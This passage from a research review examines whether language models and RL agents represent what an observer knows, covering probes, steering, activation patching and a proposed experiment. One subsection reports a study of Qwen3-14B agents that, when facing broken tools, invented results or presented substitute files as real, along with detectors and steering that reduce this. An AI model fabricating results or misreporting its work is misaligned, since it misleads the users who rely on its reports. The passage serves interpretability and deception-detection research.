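| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, four-way probe direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

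Steering along the random direction had almost no effect, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the result. But steering along the direction for the character's belief alone did not help either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the facts may have been too strong for this steering to overcome.

In DeepSeek, losses on true-belief stories largely offset the gain on false-belief ones. The share of stories in which it got exactly one version right rose from 46% to 61%. In Mistral, that share fell from 66% to 35%. A model that gets only one version right has usually given the same answer to both, so steering seems to have made Mistral more sensitive to what the character saw and DeepSeek less sensitive.

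A general push towards the original state would explain both results. Mistral began with a strong bias towards the current state, and the push may have weakened this bias enough for the model's information about the character to determine more answers. DeepSeek began closer to an even balance, so the same push may have biased it towards the original state. Some steered answers fit this explanation. In one, Mistral correctly answered that a teacher believed his projector was ready to use, then added "before the power outage". Steering may have made the model answer about an earlier time rather than about what the teacher knew.

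The direction found with forward belief questions also improved Mistral's answers to other questions. Its score on both versions rose from 26% to 33% for forward action questions and from 16% to 22% for backward belief questions. In DeepSeek, the direction helped with forward action questions (31% to 37%) but not with backward belief questions (29% to 28%). On ToMi, a separate set of stories, it raised Mistral's score on false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%. Mistral's scores on general language and knowledge tests hardly changed.

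This transfer is some evidence that the computation serves more than one question. It is weaker support than transfer to new evidence about the observer would be, because a preference for the original state would also help on every kind of false-belief question.

### Larger models, altered prompts and newer replications

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probes to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. They applied the probes to the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Probe accuracy on the character's belief generally rose with model size, to about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Further training to follow instructions raised it by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models. Accuracy was highest from the middle layers on.

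For the facts, even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters reached 95%, and the first layers were generally enough. Such a small network is unlikely to follow the stories well, which supports the suspicion that simple features of the text reveal which statement is true.

Bortoletto and colleagues used two controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, and probes that used a few summary dimensions instead of all the activations kept most of their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the networks have structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations. The controls are evidence against the explanation that the probes succeeded merely because they had too many adjustable weights. But if the researchers scored the shuffled-label probes on held-out stories, those probes would have stayed at chance whatever the networks represented, because random labels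 on new stories can't be predicted. A network that applied the rule about "sees" and "does not see" would also pass both controls.

They then changed the prompt without changing what the character knew. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or an extra statement from another story, made the probes less accurate on the character's belief. Stating the character's initial belief made them more accurate. Their accuracy on the facts stayed at about 95% or above. The probes evidently read the character's belief less reliably than the facts, but this doesn't show whether the model's own answers would have become less accurate by as much.

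Bortoletto and colleagues steered models without probes. They took the average difference between the activations after a correct belief statement and after an incorrect one, and added it while the model answered. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose from 47% to 91% on forward belief and from 31% to 87% on backward belief. A push towards one state of the world could not produce these gains, because the two versions require different answers. The added vector might instead encode "this answer is correct". It also improved scores on control stories where nothing relevant changed and the character had no false belief, which supports this interpretation.

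Their scores for the smallest Llama-2 model show that a paired score can be misleading. Without steering, the model scored 44% on true-belief stories, 44% on false-belief stories and 44% on getting both versions right, in all three tasks. It must have answered both versions of each story correctly or both incorrectly, probably because it always chose the same letter. Steering with Zhu and colleagues' method raised all three scores to 54% on two of the tasks, which may mean only that the model switched to the other letter.

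Bortoletto and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2025, but all the models they tested date from 2023. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds (2025)* repeated the head-by-head probes on LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also processes video, and found many heads from which a linear probe could decode the character's belief. This extends the finding to another kind of model, using the same type of evidence.

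*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses more careful stories. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Across the stories, who acts last varies independently of whom Carol sees, so the model cannot reliably succeed by repeating the last colour.

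Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time overall, but it was 28 percentage points more accurate in one order than in the other. Versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with about 7 billion parameters succeeded in both orders. When the researchers changed whom the character saw, the answer changed in 99% of cases. These models evidently use the description of what she saw, although that description still relies on explicit words such as "sees".

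Steele and colleagues also used interchange interventions and concluded from the results that the models store the colour without marking it as a belief or a fact, then select the right one when questioned. If so, a probe's result may depend heavily on where in the text it reads the activations, and a failure at one position would not show that the model can't work out the belief when asked.

### Probes that predict deception

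A network can carry a signal that it is about to mislead someone even if it doesn't represent what that person knows. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for such a signal in agents based on Qwen3-14B. They gave the agents tasks with obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. Some agents reported the problem, while others invented results or presented a substitute file as the real one.

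For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed the outcome and averaged the activations from the steps before it. Their detector compared this average with those from honest and deceptive training runs. They trained it on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, half of them deceptive. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 50%.

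The detector reached 89.4% when given every step before the revealing one, and 90.4% without the last seven of those steps. The second figure covers only runs with more than seven steps before the revealing one, mostly from longer kinds of task, so it doesn't show that the signal was just as strong earlier in the same runs. The detectors averaged 51.2% when given only the first step of a run and 80.0% when given the first ten.

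Li and colleagues also steered the runs the detector flagged, adding the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at every layer. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, while 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. Steering clearly affected the agents' behaviour, but it could have done so by making them more willing to admit failure to anyone.

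The labels in this study record what the agent later did, not what the user knew, and Li and colleagues caution that the labels are not evidence of intent. The user relied on the agent's report in every run, so a detector could succeed by identifying when the agent had run out of options or begun to guess.

To test whether these agents represent what the user knows, an experimenter could tell the agent in half of the runs that the user's screen also shows the error. The agents might then lie less to informed users, so the user's knowledge would again be correlated with the agent's honesty. The experimenter should therefore compare informed and uninformed users separately within the honest runs and within the deceptive runs. A probe could also succeed just by detecting the sentence about the screen, so the same probe should work when the agent learns what the user knows in another way, such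 as from a log showing that the user opened the error report.

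## Changing internal states to test whether they drive behaviour

Zhu and colleagues' probes showed that a network can hold information about an observer without using it in its answers. Their steering changed the answers, but perhaps only by biasing the model towards the earlier state of the world. *Playing Along* (2026) changed the prompt instead of the internal state. In its task, a language model tries to fool an attacker, and adding the attacker's prior knowledge to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 58.7% to 99.3%. This result doesn't show whether the model would have worked out unaided what the attacker knew, or which internal variable carried that information.

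An interchange intervention runs the network on a second input (the *counterfactual* run) and copies activations from that run into the *original* run. It is more exact because the network itself computed the copied activations. If the agent's action doesn't change, the policy may not use the information that a probe can read from the activations that were replaced.

A changed action is weak evidence by itself, since damaging a network also changes what it does. Researchers therefore write down an algorithm they think the network follows, make the same swap in the algorithm, and work out the resulting answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the altered network and the altered algorithm give the same answer. If a patch only damaged a language model so that it chose at random among three answers, this accuracy would be about 33%.

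### Two characters and two drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this method to find out how language models answer questions about belief. They needed pairs of stories that differ in a single element. Changing one event in a BigToM story often makes the rest incoherent, so they wrote a simpler set of stories called CausalToM.

In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Bob believes the bottle contains beer. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "unknown", because he didn't see what Carla did.

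Only three of the 15 models the researchers tried exceeded 80% accuracy both with and without sentences about who could observe whom: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without such sentences and 31% with them. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly before any intervention.

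### How the model looks up an answer

A language model reads the story before the question, so it cannot yet determine which facts it will need. Prakash and colleagues propose that it labels the facts and looks them up later. The model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, a code for whether it came first or second in the story. In a *lookback*, the model stores one copy of a code (the address) next to information it may need and sends another copy (the pointer) to the place where it will need that information. An attention head then finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the information stored there.

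A question about what Carla believes the cup contains takes two lookbacks:

1. In the *binding lookback*, the activations at the word "coffee" hold the codes for Carla and the cup. The question mentions both, and their codes travel to the end of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". The match with "coffee" brings back the code "second drink".
2. In the *answer lookback*, the code "second drink" serves as the pointer and brings back the word "coffee".

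The patches located these steps in Llama-3-70B as follows.

| Layers | Position in the text | What the activations there hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers in the story | Whether each came first or second |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Codes for the drink and for its character and container |
| 34–52 | Final colon | "First drink" or "second drink" |
| After 56 | Final colon | The drink's name |

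The binding lookback happens at around layer 34 and the answer lookback between layers 52 and 56.

### Why the patched model answers "beer"

The test of the answer lookback used pairs of stories like this one:

- **Original:** Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, the second drink.
- **Counterfactual:** Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. Carla believes the cup contains tea, the first drink.

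The researchers ran the model on the original story but replaced its activations at the final colon with those from the counterfactual story. If those activations hold the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they hold only the code "first drink", it should look up the first drink in the *original* story and answer "beer". If they hold nothing the model uses, it should still answer "coffee".

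With patches after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. With patches between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original question and doesn't appear in the counterfactual story.

A patch that just suppressed "coffee" might also make the model answer "beer", the only other drink in the story. With three drinks, suppression would leave two candidates, and the model would often pick the wrong one. Prakash and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, containers and drinks, and report that the model uses the same mechanism. This makes suppression an unlikely explanation.

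Another experiment tested where the codes come from. In the proposed binding lookback, the address and the pointer both come from the codes at the names and containers. Changing those codes did not change the answer, as predicted, since the address and the pointer would still match. Changing the codes while holding the activations at the drinks fixed switched the answer to the other drink, as predicted if this breaks the match.

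The researchers also swapped only a small part of the activations. If h_o is the original list of activations and h_c the counterfactual one, the patched list is

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o,

where W keeps only a few chosen directions and I − W keeps everything else. They trained the choice of directions on separate examples, with a penalty for using more of them. These narrower patches had the same effects in Llama-3-70B.

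### When one character can observe the other

Some CausalToM stories add two sentences, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Given these sentences, the model should answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. In these experiments, the original story stated that the character in the question could not observe the other, and the counterfactual stated that he could. A successful patch changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

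| Activations copied from the counterfactual | Layers where the patch worked |
|---|---|
| Sentences about who can observe whom | 10–23 |
| Question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

Neither patch worked on its own between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. They suggest that the model creates a code for the relation between the two characters and keeps one copy at the visibility sentences and another at the question, so replacing only one copy would leave the two mismatched.

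The patches show that the model's reading of these sentences controls what it attributes to Bob. They are weaker evidence for a lookback, because the same gap could appear if the model instead moved the information from the sentences to the question over several layers. Each single patch would then affect only part of that information.

It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character, which would let the model find what Carla did. When they stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the patches worked less often, which fits this idea. With only two characters, though, the experiment cannot distinguish a code for "Carla" from one for "the other person". Stories with three characters could separate the two, but none of the three models answered such stories consistently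 when visibility sentences were included.

### The same patches in BigToM

Prakash and colleagues ran some of these tests on BigToM, using Llama-3-70B. In one pair, the correct answer about the oat milk story was "almond milk", the second of its two states. The counterfactual was an unrelated story whose correct answer, "thrilling plot", was its first state. Patches at the end of the prompt changed the answer to "oat milk" between layers 33 and 51, and to "thrilling plot" after layer 59. These layers are close to those in CausalToM.

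Replacing the sentence about what the character saw worked up to layer 17, and replacing the question worked after layer 26. This pattern also resembles the one in CausalToM, and these stories include false beliefs. The researchers call these results preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment.

However, the directions encoding the correct state differed considerably between the two sets of stories. The model seems to follow a similar procedure in both but store the intermediate result differently. This counts against a single reusable variable, because a patch that isolates the variable in one kind of story might do nothing in another.

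### Whether a lookup system can be an observer model

CausalToM is a weaker test of whether a model represents what observers know than its questions suggest. Each character fills a different container and nobody changes anything afterwards, so a character may or may not know what a container holds, but never has a false belief about it. Without the visibility sentences, a question about what Bob believes the bottle contains has the same answer as a question about what he put in it. The model also doesn't have to supply the rule that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing, because the instructions include it.

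The visibility sentences state the relation directly, as BigToM's stories do, so the model never has to infer it from a scene. The code for visibility could therefore just encode the words "can observe", and the patches would have worked equally well.

Selecting only correct cases is less of a concern for Llama-3-70B, which answered 95% of stories correctly without visibility sentences and 92% with them. But the analysis explains only how the model reaches correct answers and doesn't show what goes wrong when it fails. In weaker models, the correct cases could come from a different, less reliable procedure.

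The most serious doubt is whether the lookbacks have anything to do with observers. Earlier research cited by Prakash and colleagues found that language models use similar codes to track ordinary objects and their properties. An experimenter could test how general the visibility lookback is by replacing observation with another relation, such as "Bob's account can open Carla's folder", and asking which files Bob's account can reach. If the same patch changed that answer, the code would represent something like access rather than sight.

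Such a result would not rule out an observer model. A payroll program and a chess program use the same memory operations, yet the payroll program still has a variable for each salary. Similarly, a language model could build a representation of Bob's knowledge out of general lookups. The test is whether the result of those lookups behaves as one variable that many kinds of evidence can set and many decisions use. Prakash and colleagues varied one kind of evidence, a sentence about who can observe whom, and one kind of question. The mechanism they describe could support a reusable observer model, but their experiments don't show whether the models have one.

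### Reading activations with a second copy of the model

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, used patching to look for beliefs, desires and intentions in negotiations and attempts at persuasion. They ran one copy of a language model on a conversation, inserted its activations from a chosen layer into a second copy, and asked the second copy about the speakers' mental states. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

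The answers were most accurate when the activations came from early layers. In the negotiations, Llama-3 correctly identified the first speaker's desires in 37.4% of cases with activations from layer 0, 40.8% with those from layer 2 and 2.4% with those from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that the models represent mental states mainly in their early layers, and report that ordinary probes gave similar results.

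At layer 0, however, the model has barely processed the conversation, so the second copy can treat the activations much like the text and do the reasoning itself, which a linear probe could not. Low scores for late layers may mean only that the second copy couldn't extract information from activations in that form.

The method Li and colleagues call steering is closer to training. They added small sets of adjustable weights to the early layers of the first copy and trained them until the second copy output the labelled mental states. With Llama-3, this raised accuracy on the first speaker's desires at layer 24 from 2.4% to 51.5%. The trained system also wrote better replies in 100 test negotiations. Human judges rated its use of mental states at 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.165 for the original model and 0.310 for a version with adjustable weights in more layers.

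The improved replies are useful evidence that training on questions about mental states can carry over to conversation. They are weak evidence about what the original model represented, because the training supplied the labels. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* describes a more direct intervention that steers selected attention heads in a multimodal model without retraining it, but this method raises the same questions as Zhu and colleagues' steering. A direct test in the negotiations would copy activations from a conversation where the other speaker wants firewood into one where she wants water, and check whether the model changes its offer.

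### When patching gives a misleading result

The effect of a patch also depends on the rest of the network. Suppose two attention heads can each signal that Bob can observe Carla, and the model scores 1 if it answers "coffee" and 0 if it answers "unknown".

| Patch to one head | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its signal when both heads carry it | No effect | Score falls by 1 |
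| Add its signal when neither head carries it | Score rises by 1 | No effect |

In the first case, an experimenter who only removes the signal would conclude that neither head matters. In the second, an experimenter who only adds it would reach the same wrong conclusion. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two measurements are related by

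effect of removing = effect of adding + interaction,

where the interaction is how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything else. It is −1 in the first column and +1 in the second.

They found large interactions in GPT-2, an older language model, on a task that requires it to name the right person at the end of a sentence. In the smallest version, the attention head with the largest effect when added (2.58) had an effect of only 0.29 when removed, which ranked it twelfth. Across all heads, the correlation between the rankings for adding and removing was as low as 0.15 in a larger version of the model, and 0.10 in a still larger version on another task. Interactions shrink as the two prompts become more alike. In a grammar test where the prompts differed by only one word, the correlation was 0.996.

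This is a smaller problem for Prakash and colleagues' main results than for a study that ranks components by importance. Their conclusions depend on whether the model gives a particular predicted answer, and an unexplained interaction is unlikely to produce "beer" repeatedly. Their failed patches are harder to interpret. The gap between layers 24 and 31 is an interaction, since replacing both parts had an effect that replacing either one alone did not. They also patched visibility in CausalToM only from "cannot observe" to "can observe". The reverse patch could fail if the model had a backup route for the same information.

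### A planning agent as a precedent

Researchers have successfully combined probes and interventions in a reinforcement learning agent, but to study planning rather than whether the agent represents what an observer knows. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent has no built-in model of the game, so any planning it does must be learned.

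The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction. A second set predicted whether the agent would next push a box off the square and in which direction. Both sets were much more accurate when trained on the agent's activations than on the raw board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five time steps at the start, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was still working out a plan.

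Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never step here" at the squares on the short route, and its direction for the right move at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
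|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were similar in size to the probe directions, so disturbance alone cannot explain the difference. The agent also had to carry out a coherent alternative over many steps, which is harder than changing a single answer.

No one seems to have done a comparable study of a reinforcement learning agent's representation of an observer's knowledge. Ostrow and colleagues changed activations that identified an opponent's strategy, not activations that identified what the opponent had seen. Michelson and colleagues could replace the part of their Standoff agent that judged the opponent's view, but only because they had built it as a separate module. An experimenter could adapt the Sokoban method by training probes for which squares a competitor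 can see, then adding the direction for "unseen" to the agent's activations at the food's square. If this made the agent take the food, it would show that the agent's policy uses this information when feeding, but not that it uses it in other situations.

### Changing what one observer knows

A test of a reusable observer model also has to separate one observer from another. The nearest precedent, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), trained a network to predict sequences produced by two simple interacting programs, each with a hidden state. The network kept its estimates of the two hidden states in separate parts of its activations. Replacing the estimate for one program moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to the correct predictions under the new estimate.

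Separate estimates also save space. A network needs 2⁵ − 1 = 31 numbers to store a probability for every combination of five observers being informed or uninformed, but only five if it can treat the observers as independent. In this experiment, though, the estimates were the network's own beliefs about the programs, not representations of what either program had seen. Ehrlich and colleagues also tested only one behaviour, predicting the sequence, and the same intervention did not work well for some other pairs of programs.

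The decisive experiment would test this kind of patch on two different decisions. Suppose an agent shares an environment with a red competitor and a blue one, and each may or may not see where the experimenter hides food. In some trials, a competitor arrives and the agent must either take the food or leave it. In others, the competitor asks where the food is, and the agent can point to the wrong place. Pointing to the wrong place earns a reward if the competitor doesn't know where the food is and a penalty if it does. Before any patch, the agent must make both decisions correctly for both competitors.

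The experiment then has three steps:

1. The experimenter finds the few directions in the activations that control feeding decisions about the red competitor, without using any trials that involve lying.
2. In the original run, both competitors see the food being hidden. In the counterfactual, the red competitor still faces the food but a barrier blocks its view, while the blue one sees everything.
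3. The experimenter copies the chosen part of the activations from the counterfactual after the hiding and before either competitor arrives, then tests all four decisions.

| How the agent works | Feeding, red | Lying, red | Feeding, blue | Lying, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cue rule (facing) | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Task-specific computation | Changes | No change | No change | No change |
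| Reusable observer model | Changes | Changes | No change | No change |
| General signal that the food is safe | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The first step matters because copying a whole layer could give a false positive. An agent with separate computations for feeding and lying might hold both results in that layer, so the patch would change both decisions. The facing cue is the same in both runs so that a rule based on it cannot produce the effect.

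For each decision, the experimenter can measure

(patched rate − original rate) / (counterfactual rate − original rate).

Suppose the agent lies to the red competitor in 10% of trials when that competitor is informed and 90% when it is uninformed. If the patch raises the rate from 10% to 74%, it has closed 80% of the gap. The change in the rate of lying to the blue competitor, whose knowledge is the same in both runs, can be divided by the same 80-point gap, and the result should be near zero. Random directions of equal size should have little effect on lying to either competitor, and the agent should still find the food when it is alone. Running the patch in reverse, from uninformed to informed, would help reveal a backup route.

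A further trial would test whether different kinds of evidence set the same internal variable. The red competitor would see nothing but would learn the food's location from a third party. If the directions found in trials with barriers can also make the agent treat this competitor as uninformed, they represent more than a blocked line of sight.

Experimenters could run a similar test on language models, using stories about three characters. They would patch the model's internal state to change its representation of what Bob knows about the cup, then ask the model what Bob believes the cup contains and whether Carla could convince him that it holds tea. The model's answers to the same questions about the third character, Dan, should not change. The models that Prakash and colleagues studied were too unreliable on stories with three characters and visibility sentences, so the test first requires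 an open model that answers questions about such stories correctly without patching.
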